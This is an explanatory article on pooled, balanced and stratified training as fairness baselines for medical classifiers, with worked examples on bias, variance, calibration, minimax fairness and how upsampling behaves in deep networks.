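# Pooled, balanced and stratified training as fairness baselines for medical classifiers

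## What are pooled, balanced and stratified training?

Pooled, balanced and stratified training are three ways of fitting a medical classifier to data from different groups of patients. Pooled training fits one model to all patients together, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Balanced training also fits one model, but makes every group count equally, usually by repeating data from patients in the smaller groups. Stratified training fits a separate model for each group, using only that group's data. Researchers use these simple methods as baselines for judging more elaborate ways of making medical AI fairer.

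*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) calls the three baselines ERM, Balanced ERM and Stratified ERM. ERM stands for "empirical risk minimisation", the machine learning term for choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. It has one X-ray from each of 1,000 past patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a radiologist has marked each image as showing the condition or not. These marked images are the training set. The software is a classifier, a function that takes an image and returns an estimate of the patient's risk as a number between 0 and 1. The hospital picks a threshold and flags every image that scores above it.

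Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model so that its estimates fit the radiologist's marks. The loss measures how poorly the model's estimate fits for each patient. In this work, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For a patient with a collapsed lung, the loss is about 0.11 if the model's estimate was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

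Groups A and B are protected groups, meaning sets of patients who share a recorded attribute such as sex, age band, or race and ethnicity. A nine-to-one split is realistic. Zhang and colleagues report that Black patients make up 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays from Boston, and 5.4% of CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford.

### The three recipes

Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for patient $i$'s image, $y_i$ for the radiologist's mark and $\ell$ for the loss. There are $n$ patients in $G$ groups, with $n_g$ patients in group $g$. The average loss within one group is

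$$L_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

**Pooled training** minimises the average over everybody:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\;=\;\min_f\;\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(f).$$

The right-hand side weights each group's loss by the group's size, so in the hospital's case the computer minimises $0.9\,L_A + 0.1\,L_B$. In practice it draws a small random batch of patients without regard to group, computes their loss, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until the loss on a held-out set of patients stops improving.

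**Balanced training** replaces the group shares with equal weights:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}L_g(f).$$

With two groups, balanced training minimizes $0.5\,L_A + 0.5\,L_B$. It differs from pooled training only in that each batch contains equal numbers from each group, or the losses are weighted to the same effect.

**Stratified training** solves one problem per group:

$$\min_{f_g} \; L_g(f_g)\quad\text{for each } g.$$

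In stratified training, the developer uses the ordinary procedure to train one model on the 900 patients in group A and another on the 100 in group B, and keeps both.

The choice of average can change which model training selects. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and group B makes up 10%. One candidate model has a loss of 0.20 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and another has losses of 0.25 and 0.40. The pooled averages are 0.24 and 0.265, so pooled training selects the first model. The balanced averages are 0.40 and 0.325, so balanced training selects the second, which has a slightly higher loss in the large group but a much lower loss in the small one.

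Stratified training avoids this compromise. On the training data, the best model for group B alone fits group B at least as well as any shared model of the same type. This guarantee doesn't extend to new patients, because a model trained on only 100 patients may have learned patterns specific to them. The next section covers how much the other 900 patients can help and when they do harm.

A recipe also covers how the developer chooses training settings, such as the size of the network and the size of each adjustment. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the recipes on hospital records and chose settings to match each one. For pooled training, they picked the settings with the lowest average loss over all held-out patients. For balanced training, they picked those with the lowest average of the group losses,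 and for stratified training, they picked the best settings for each group separately. A developer who balances the training data but selects the final model by overall accuracy partly returns to pooling.

The terms have fairly consistent meanings across medical fields. In dermatology, for instance, *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) uses "stratified" for models trained on a single group of skin types and compares them with a model trained on an equal mix.

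### Four ways to make groups count equally

Balanced training is one objective with several implementations, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

- **Upsampling** repeats patients from the smaller group. Each of the 100 patients in group B appears nine times, which gives 900 entries for each group and a training set of 1,800. There are still only 100 different people in group B.
- **Downsampling** discards patients from the larger group. As *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) puts it in a formula, the data shrink to the number of groups times the size of the smallest. Here that leaves 200 patients, and 800 marked X-rays go unused.
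- **Reweighting** keeps every patient once and multiplies the losses. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, give the weight as $n/(n_g G)$, which comes to 0.56 for each patient in group A and 5 for each patient in group B. Both groups then carry a total weight of 500.
- **Equal-share minibatches** do the balancing as training runs. In a batch of 64, the computer draws 32 patients from each group. A given patient in group B then turns up in roughly one batch in three, and a given patient in group A in one batch in 28.

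*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) used the last method to train networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. The study drew Black subjects with replacement until each batch had as many Black subjects as White subjects, so the same person could appear twice in a batch.

Kumar and Rose show that upsampling and reweighting have the same expected objective, the plain average of the group losses, and that downsampling shares it in the limit of unlimited data. A small group of 100 patients is far from that limit. Downsampling discards data, while upsampling and reweighting rely heavily on a few patients, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) attributes some failures in long training runs to this reliance.

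Balancing groups is also different from balancing outcomes. Repeating the patients with collapsed lungs until they match the number without makes a rare condition common in the training data, and Kumar and Rose warn that models trained this way overestimate risk. Upsampling group B, by contrast, leaves the frequency of the condition within group B unchanged. Some non-medical papers do not separate the two. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) defines a group as a combination of outcome and attribute, so its balancing equalises both, and applying its results to protected groups requires some care.

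### Who needs to know a patient's group, and when

Pooled training needs no group labels, although measuring the model's performance for each group requires them. Balanced training needs labels to build the model, but it produces a single model that the hospital can run on a new patient whose group it does not know. Stratified training needs labels to split the training data, and again for every new patient to choose which model to use.

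A shared model also needs group membership for new patients if the developer used it as an input in training. Pfohl and colleagues included race, ethnicity and sex among the inputs for some of their hospital records.

Group labels are often missing or poorly defined. In the same study, the category "Other race/ethnicity" included patients who had declined to answer or whose answer was unknown. A stratified system would send all of these patients to one model, even if they had little in common.

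In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out a further problem: separate models require groups that do not overlap, whereas a shared model can serve groups defined by race, by sex and by combinations of the two. Every patient has a sex, an age and an ethnicity, so a developer who stratifies must pick one attribute or cross them all, and crossing them quickly makes the groups small. The two sexes, four age bands and three ethnic categories that Zhang and colleagues used produce 24 groups. If the attributes were independent, Black women aged 80 and over would make up about 0.35% of CheXpert, or some 225 of its 64,427 patients.

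Group labels may matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them, even when all groups share one model. Idrissi and colleagues found that when they selected models without group labels, accuracy in the worst group fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Their four benchmarks were not medical, so the size of the drop may not transfer to medical classifiers.

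### Measuring how well a group is served

Once the hospital has set a threshold, it can measure two rates. The true positive rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it:

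$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n^{+}n^{-}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i)>f(x_j)],$$

where $n^{+}$ and $n^{-}$ are the numbers of patients with and without the condition. With 50 of each there are 2,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the model ranks 2,000 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. When researchers compute AUROC for one group, they compare only patients inside that group, so the figure contains no information about whether the model ranks patients of group A unfairly against patients of group B.

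AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Halving every risk estimate would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the condition. For the model to be calibrated for a protected group, the same agreement must hold within that group.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for ten-year cardiovascular risk that had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 men in every 1,000 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. Guidance on medical prediction models, such as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), therefore recommends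 reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot.

Balancing can affect calibration because it changes the mix of patients in the training set. In MIMIC-CXR, about 4.0% of X-rays from White patients and 1.8% of those from Black patients are labeled as showing a collapsed lung. If groups A and B had these rates, respectively, the condition's frequency would be 3.8% in the pooled training set and 2.9% in the balanced one. For a model that could not distinguish the groups, balanced training would lower the average risk estimate by about a quarter. Real models can often partly infer group membership, so the shift should usually be smaller, but it is still a reason to check calibration after balancing.

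### Minimax fairness and equalised odds

Worst-group error is the error of the group for which the model performs worst. Minimax fairness is the aim of making it as low as possible. With $\varepsilon_g(f)$ for the error of model $f$ in group $g$, the target is

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\varepsilon_g(f).$$

The error can be any suitable measure, such as the share of wrong decisions or one minus the AUROC. Nobody knows the lowest worst-group error achievable on a real dataset, so Zhang and colleagues compare models and call one fairer than another if its worst-group error is lower.

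Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires that, among patients with the same true outcome, the prediction be independent of the group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be equal across groups.

The two aims can favour different models. Suppose the hospital tests two models on 100 new patients from each group, 50 with a collapsed lung and 50 without.

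| Model | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | 90% (45 of 50) | 10% (5 of 50) | 10 |
| Model 1 | B | 80% (40 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) | 20 |
| Model 2 | A | 76% (38 of 50) | 24% (12 of 50) | 24 |
| Model 2 | B | 76% (38 of 50) | 24% (12 of 50) | 24 |

Model 1 is better under minimax fairness because its worst-group error is 20 per 100, compared with 24 for Model 2. Only Model 2 satisfies equalised odds, although it misses seven more sick patients in group A and two more in group B than Model 1 does. Choosing Model 2 for this reason would be levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for some group and better for none.

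An even starker way to satisfy the requirement is to reverse one in eight of Model 1's decisions for group A, at random. On average, group A's true positive rate falls to 80% and its false positive rate rises to 20%, matching group B's, but nobody in group B benefits. Diana and colleagues describe a general version of this method for equalizing error rates, which finds the minimax model and then raises the error rate of every group that is doing better than the worst. They take it as an argument against pursuing equal errors, at least where the aim is to help the people who are badly served.

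Hardt and colleagues had a reasonable case for their criterion, though. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies it, and a model that works well only for the majority fails, so a developer who must meet it has a reason to collect better data on the minority. Hardt and colleagues also acknowledged that a useless model can pass, since one that flags everybody has equal rates in all groups. Another drawback in medicine is that when the condition is more common in one group than another, an imperfect risk score cannot in general be calibrated within every group and also satisfy the version of equalised odds that applies to scores.

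Minimax fairness has its own weakness, because it ignores the gap between groups' error rates. A model with error rates of 1% and 20% in the two groups ranks the same as one with 19% and 20%. Ignoring the gap seems mostly right for a diagnostic tool, because a correct diagnosis in group A takes nothing from group B. It is less obviously right when the model allocates something scarce, such as places in a care programme.

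### Why simple recipes serve as baselines

None of the three recipes enforces equalised odds, and balanced training lowers the average of the group errors but not necessarily the largest one. Other methods target equalised odds or the largest group error directly. During training, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) increases the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. Other methods penalise differences between groups, or train a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's output. Each of these methods has extra settings to tune.

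The baselines help show where an improvement comes from. If a new method beats pooled training but only matches balanced training, the gain probably comes from equal weighting and the method's other parts add nothing. Idrissi and colleagues made this argument with their four benchmarks. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for pooled training, 78.4% for upsampling by equal-share minibatches, 78.8% for downsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Most of group DRO's lead came from a single text dataset, and a pass through the data took 39 minutes with group DRO, compared with 5 with downsampling. In the chest X-ray benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, no method beat balanced training for the worst-served group.

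A baseline is informative only if it is well tuned. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used more than 10,000 hours of processor time to tune every method on seven image datasets, two of them of skin conditions. Many of the fairness methods did not reliably outperform a well-tuned pooled model. The most consistent improvement came from randomly distorting the training images, a general-purpose technique that does not use group labels. Tan and colleagues also use the pooled baseline in their standard of success, which says that a fairness method does no harm only if no group's error is higher than it would be under pooled training. Model 2 in the table would fail that test if Model 1 were the pooled model.

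## Why can data from other patients help or harm a small group?

Data from other patients help a small group by reducing variance, the part of a model's error that depends on which patients happened to be in the training set. They also harm the group by adding bias, the error that arises when a shared model is pulled towards patterns that hold for other patients but not for the group. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much the groups really differ and how many patients the small group has.

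### One number for each group

The trade-off is easiest to work out when the model is a single number. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate average blood pressure in each group, again from 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. We measure blood pressure in units of the standard deviation within each group, so the variance is 1, and call the difference between the true averages $d$. If the standard deviation is 15 mmHg, $d=0.1$ means a difference of 1.5 mmHg.

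With squared error as the loss, the best shared estimate is a weighted average of the two groups' sample averages:

$$\hat m = w\,\bar y_A+(1-w)\,\bar y_B.$$

The weight $w$ on group A is 0.9 in pooled training and 0.5 in balanced training. Stratified training sets it to 0 for group B's estimate and to 1 for group A's.

Over many possible training sets, the estimate misses group B's true average by $wd$ on average, which is the bias. An average of $n$ patients has variance $1/n$, so the variance of the estimate is $w^2/900+(1-w)^2/100$. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

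$$\text{error}_B=w^2d^2+\frac{w^2}{900}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{100}.$$

For group A the bias is $(1-w)d$ and the variance is the same. Putting in the weights gives these errors:

| Training | Error in group B | Error in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $0.81d^2+0.001$ | $0.01d^2+0.001$ |
| Balanced | $0.25d^2+0.0028$ | $0.25d^2+0.0028$ |
| Stratified | $0.01$ | $0.0011$ |

If the groups do not differ, pooling cuts group B's error to a tenth of that of a separate estimate. As $d$ grows, the bias toward group A's 900 patients soon outweighs this gain. For group B, pooling is best while $d$ is below about 0.056, balancing is best from there to about 0.17, and a separate estimate is best beyond that. These thresholds correspond to blood pressure differences of about 0.8 and 2.5 mmHg. Group A's error is never higher than group B's in this example, so the same thresholds apply to worst-group error.

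More patients reduce the variance but not the bias, so both thresholds fall as the dataset grows. With 9,000 patients in one group and 1,000 in the other, the thresholds would be about 0.018 and 0.054. At a difference of 0.1, balancing is therefore better in the smaller dataset, and training separately is better in the larger one.

Separating the groups only if a test finds a significant difference would often give the wrong answer here. The observed difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of 0.105. At $d=0.17$, where separation starts to help group B, a test at the usual 5% level would therefore detect the difference only a little over a third of the time.

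### What balancing costs the larger group

For any $d$ in this example, balancing gives group A a higher error than pooled training or separate estimates would. At $d=0.1$, switching from pooled to balanced training lowers group B's error from 0.0091 to 0.0053 but raises group A's from 0.0011 to 0.0053. The average error over all 1,000 patients nearly triples. Balancing is still the best of the three recipes under minimax fairness, but it fails the no-harm standard of Tan and colleagues, which compares each group's error with its error under pooled training. Separate estimates would leave group A's error almost the same as under pooled training.

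Some of group A's loss comes from a smaller effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate with the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. Pooled training gives every patient the same weight, so its effective sample size is 1,000. Balanced training by reweighting or upsampling reduces this to 360, because each patient in group B then counts nine times as much as one in group A. Balanced training by downsampling reduces it to 200.

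For group B, an effective sample size of 360 is still much better than the 100 patients it has alone, but adding more patients from group A would barely increase that number. With two groups, the effective sample size of balanced training is always less than four times the size of the smaller group, so here it stays below 400.

### When hospitals pool their data

The same arithmetic applies when the groups are hospitals. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derived exact errors for hospitals that combine their estimates without sharing patient records. Their formula averages over possible differences between hospitals, whereas the example above uses one fixed difference. For two groups, the formula multiplies the average $d^2$ by the same factors as in the example.

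In one of their illustrations, the variance within each hospital is 10 and the variance of the true averages between hospitals is 1. With three hospitals of 5 patients each, the expected error is 2 if each hospital uses only its own data and 1.3 if they pool their data. With 25 patients each, the error is 0.4 with separate data and 0.8 with pooled data. When hospitals are of equal size, pooling helps if each has fewer patients than the within-hospital variance divided by the between-hospital variance, which here is 10.

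The group with the most data is not always a small group's most useful partner, even when nobody knows in advance which groups are alike. If two hospitals have 5 patients each and a third has 25, the small ones have the lowest error, 1.5, when they pool only with each other. Adding the large hospital raises their error slightly, to 1.55, because its patients then dominate the shared estimate.

A realistic model has many numbers to estimate, and this increases random error. For a linear regression with $D$ normally distributed inputs, Donahue and Kleinberg give the expected error from training on $n$ patients, when the noise has variance 1, as

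$$\frac{D}{n-D-1}.$$

With 100 patients, the error is 0.11 for a model with 10 inputs and 1.02 for one with 50. If 1,000 patients all followed the same pattern, the error with 50 inputs would be 0.05. Pooling can therefore help a small group more when the model is complex, and the groups can differ more before pooling becomes harmful.

### Can one model fit two patterns?

The single-number example exaggerates the pull because it uses the same estimate for everybody. A classifier can give different answers to different patients, so if it is flexible enough and its inputs identify a patient's group, directly or indirectly, it may fit both groups' patterns at once.

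Giving a shared classifier each patient's group is not always enough. Suppose that a positive blood test means disease in group A and no disease in group B, while a negative test means the reverse. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the patient if the total passes a threshold. Because it has only one weight for the blood test, adding group membership as an input shifts the total for everybody in a group but cannot reverse the test's effect on it. If the four combinations of group and test result are equally common, any shared linear classifier gets at least one of them wrong, for an error rate of at least 25%, while a separate linear classifier for each group can classify all four correctly.

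Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, used a case like this to study what they call the cost of coupling. It is the most that a shared model can lose, over all possible populations $\mathcal{D}$, compared with separate models of the same type:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{c}L_{\mathcal{D}}(c)-\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_G}L_{\mathcal{D}}(c_1,\ldots,c_G)\right].$$

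Here $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average loss over the whole population, $c$ is a shared model that may use group membership as an input, and $c_1,\ldots,c_G$ are separate models for each group. Dwork and colleagues proved that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. A tree of unlimited size has no such cost, because it can split patients by group and then classify each group separately.

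A positive cost of coupling also implies a conflict between groups. In the worst-case population, whichever shared model the developer chooses, some group could reduce its loss by at least that cost by switching to another model of the same type. But the cost of coupling describes only this worst case, and few medical tests have opposite meanings in different groups, so it does not estimate how much a real group loses.

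Dwork and colleagues also gave a milder example, in which they trained linear classifiers to recognise suits in photographs. The data included 506 pictures of people in suits, only 44 of them women. The ten pictures of women that the shared classifier scored highest included one of a woman in a tuxedo, an outfit more typical of the men in the data. Adding gender as an input did not change the top ten. Using separate classifiers for men and women replaced two of the ten, including that one, but overall accuracy was 94.5% with either approach. Dwork and colleagues call the example anecdotal, and with so few pictures it can only illustrate the majority's pull on a shared classifier.

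### The benefit of splitting

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, defined a measure for a particular population instead of the worst one. Their benefit of splitting is the reduction in worst-group loss when separate models replace the best shared model that does not receive group membership as an input:

$$\epsilon_{\text{split}}=\min_h\max_g L_g(h)\;-\;\max_g\min_{h_g}L_g(h_g).$$

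With unlimited data, the gain from giving each group its own model is never negative, since every group could keep the shared model. The size of the gain depends on how much risk differs between groups for patients with the same inputs, and on how much the groups' inputs overlap.

Suppose that X-rays from groups A and B look alike, but a given image means a 20% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B. A shared model that cannot tell the groups apart minimizes the error for the worse-served group by predicting 30%, which is off by 10 percentage points for everybody. Separate models could predict both risks exactly. When the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, separate models can reduce the average absolute error in predicted risk by exactly half the average difference in risk between the groups.

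If the groups' inputs do not overlap at all, training separate models has no benefit over a sufficiently flexible shared model, however much the patterns differ. The shared model can use group A's pattern for inputs that occur in group A and group B's pattern for the others. Wang and colleagues use an example with a single measurement to show how much the type of model matters. In group A, the values cluster around $-\mu$, and patients above $-\mu$ have the condition. In group B, the values cluster around $+\mu$, and patients below $+\mu$ have it. A model with one cut-off gets at least half the patients in one of the groups wrong. A model that flags everybody between $-\mu$ and $+\mu$ makes almost no mistakes when the clusters are far apart. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. The upper limit on the benefit of separate networks falls as the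 groups overlap less and as the network gets wider.

The pull on a small group therefore depends partly on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell the groups apart from the input or from its internal features. But removing the pull does not add data. In the blood pressure example, a model that knew each patient's group would compute two averages, and group B's error would return to 0.01. A classifier can do better if the groups have much in common. It can learn what a collapsed lung generally looks like from all 1,000 patients, and has to rely on group B's 100 patients only for the features specific to that group.

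Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on 40 public datasets, with at least 8,000 entries in each group so that lack of data would matter little. Splitting helped little wherever the best separate models were similar, but it helped a lot in the two datasets where the models clearly differed and the inputs were alike. Where both the models and the inputs differed, splitting always helped logistic regression noticeably, but for some datasets it did little for decision trees, which are more flexible. The results support the mathematics, but they give little evidence of how often patient groups differ in these ways, because the groups came from an arbitrary yes-or-no column in each dataset.

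The measured benefit of separate models also depends on the metric. If group B makes up 10% of patients and its risks differ from group A's by 20 percentage points on average, training separate models can reduce the average error over all patients by at most 2 points, but it can reduce worst-group error by as much as 10 points. A developer who looks only at overall performance could easily conclude that separate models are pointless.

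### How much data does a separate model need?

With limited data, splitting can make the worst-served group's error higher. Dwork and colleagues derived a bound that has the same two parts as the blood pressure example. It limits how far the trained model's error in group $k$ can exceed that of the best candidate model for the group. With only the group's own $n_k$ patients, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_k}\log\frac{2|C|}{\delta}},$$

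and with all $n$ patients weighted equally it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2|C|}{\delta}}+\frac{n-n_k}{n}\Delta.$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The pull $\Delta$ limits how much one model's advantage over another can differ between the groups. The groups need not have similar error rates. If every model has a higher error rate in group B by the same amount, $\Delta$ is zero and pooling causes no bias.

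The bound also gives a group size from which other groups' data should receive no weight, $n_k\ge(2/\Delta^2)\log(2|C|/\delta)$. For a million candidate models, a 5% chance of failure and $\Delta=0.1$, that size is about 3,500 patients. This is only a rough guide, because the bound covers unfavourable cases and may be far from the actual error. In Donahue and Kleinberg's exact calculation, the best weight on other groups' data becomes small but never reaches zero, which is an argument for partial pooling.

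The corresponding bound from Wang and colleagues is even looser for small groups. It includes a term that grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks as the smallest group gets larger. For a linear classifier with nine inputs, 100 patients in the smaller group and a 5% chance that the bound fails, that term is about 4.7, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The size of the smallest group is the limiting factor, as the bound implies, but the bound is too loose to help a hospital with 100 such patients decide whether to split.

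Dwork and colleagues compared separate linear regressions for each group with a single shared one on dozens of public datasets. The separate models did significantly worse on a number of them. Every group had at least 100 entries, and the models had at most 20 inputs. Adding the other group's data to each model's training set, at a lower weight, often removed the disadvantage.

### How other groups limit overfitting

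A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training patients. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) works out how much other groups' data protect a small group from overfitting. A shared model must perform reasonably well for every group, so the other groups' data rule out many models that would fit the small group's 100 patients only by chance.

Cousins and colleagues construct this list by comparing each candidate model with the best one. They make an optimistic assumption about the candidate's error in the small group and a pessimistic one about the best model's error there. If the candidate still does worse, they remove it. They then measure how well the remaining models can fit coin flips on the small group's data. A lower value of this measure, called the Rademacher average, means less room for overfitting.

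In a simple regression with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500, restricting the list lowered the estimated Rademacher average from 0.183 to 0.135 for the smallest group and from 0.075 to 0.046 for the middle one. The estimate hardly changed for the largest group, falling from 0.047 to 0.046. This matches the intuition that a group with plenty of data has little to gain from the others.

Cousins and colleagues also simulated the choice between pooling and separation, using a logistic regression with 15 inputs. The groups made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. All the inputs had a true weight of 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest, so their relation to the outcome had the same direction in every group and differed only in strength. They trained the models on increasingly large samples, repeated the runs seven times, and tested on 20,000 new cases from each group.

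Shared models almost always had lower test error than separate ones for the 20% and 5% groups. For the 5% group, a separate model did better only at the largest sample size, when the group had about 1,638 cases. That is a lot of data for a model with 15 inputs, and many hospitals would have fewer patients in their smallest groups. However, Cousins and colleagues deliberately chose similar groups to show a benefit from pooling. If the groups differed more, separate models would start to do better at smaller sample sizes, so 1,638 is not a general minimum for stratified training.

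### Model size and noisy labels

These analyses mostly concern models with fewer parameters than patients, whereas medical image networks usually have far more. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified network in which the number of parameters can vary. It compared the gap in error between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each has its own.

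The shared model could widen the gap between the two groups' errors even when the groups were the same size, so balancing group sizes does not by itself prevent this. In one set of calculations, networks with more parameters than training cases generally widened the gap, while smaller networks generally narrowed it. With strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, the gap was about the same whether the groups shared a model or had separate ones. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The theory covers linear networks and is about gaps, so it does not settle which training method gives the worst-served group the lowest error. A shared model can reduce both groups' errors and still widen the gap between them.

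Data from other patients can also help when their labels are more accurate. Subramonian and colleagues coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell low digits from high ones. They gave the wrong label to 5% of the red training pictures and 25% of the green ones. With a separate network for each colour, performance was much worse on green digits than on red ones. A shared network performed about equally well on both, because it could learn the shapes from the more accurately labelled red pictures.

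The same effect appears in the blood pressure example if group B's measurements are noisier, with a variance of 5 instead of 1. The error of a separate estimate for group B rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the variance of the pooled estimate rises only from 0.001 to 0.0014. Pooling then gives group B a more accurate estimate than separation as long as the groups differ by less than about 0.24, compared with 0.11 when both groups' measurements are equally precise.

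## What does upsampling do inside a deep network?

Upsampling trains a network on a small group's patients more often, but in a large network this may hardly change the final model. In a small model, reducing one group's errors can increase another's, and the weight given to each group determines which errors are reduced. A network that can fit every training patient can reduce all groups' training errors together. The effect of balancing then depends on when training stops, on regularisation, and on whether the developer copies patients or removes them.

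### Why the weights fade

Suppose that one image feature separates all the sick patients in the training set from all the healthy ones. The two patients nearest the border are a sick patient from group B, with a value of +1, and a healthy patient from group A, with a value of −1. Balanced training gives the patient from group B nine times the weight. A logistic model has a slope $s$, which sets how sharply the risk rises with the feature, and a cut-off where the risk is 50%. For a steep slope, the cut-off with the lowest loss on these two patients is about

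$$-\frac{\ln 9}{2s}.$$

With a slope of 5, the extra weight moves the cut-off to −0.22, further from the sick patients in group B. With a slope of 50, it moves the cut-off only to −0.022. Every training patient is already on the correct side of the cut-off, so a steeper slope always lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps raising the slope, and the cut-off moves towards zero, where it would be without the weights.

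Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting values. The weights evidently mattered little by then, although the two figures aren't quite comparable because the first uses majority votes over nine runs.

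L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect. In the example above, it would stop the slope from growing and so keep the cut-off away from zero. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also seemed to preserve some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found it awkward that the strength of the balancing then depends on a setting unrelated to the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a theory of why the weights lose their effect.

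The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four. Zhang and colleagues also started from a pretrained network and stopped early in their chest X-ray benchmark, so their weights probably still had some effect.

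### Memorising the exceptions

Fading weights do the most harm when the training data contain a shortcut, a feature such as group membership that usually accompanies the diagnosis but isn't a sign of it. Suppose that in 1,000 training images, each from a different patient, the rule "sick if from group A, healthy if from group B" is right for 950 patients, while a genuine but faint sign of the disease is right for 850. A large network can reach zero training error with either by memorising the exceptions, which number 50 for the shortcut and 150 for the genuine sign.

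Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours the solution with less memorisation. They proved this for a simplified linear model, in which memorising a patient requires larger parameters and training tends towards the solution with the smallest ones. Upsampling doesn't help, because a network that has memorised an image has also memorised its copies, but downsampling does. If the 50 exceptions split evenly between sick patients in group B and healthy patients in group A, cutting every combination of group and diagnosis to 25 patients leaves 100. The shortcut still fails for 50 of them, but the genuine sign now fails for only about 15.

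Their experiments fit this account. In one, networks learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which only 2% of the men are blond. With reweighting, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the worst group. Wide networks with no training errors misclassified more than 60% of that group, even though their average error was lower. With downsampling, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% while using only 3.4% of the images. In a simulation where the shortcut was right no more than half the time, larger models no longer did worse.

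### Copying patients or discarding them

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA and three other datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a land or water species, and the background usually matches the answer. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of identities such as race or religion are the possible shortcut. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of answer and attribute.

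| Dataset | Examples in smallest combination | Pooled | Upsampled | Downsampled | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1,387 | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 12,731 | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

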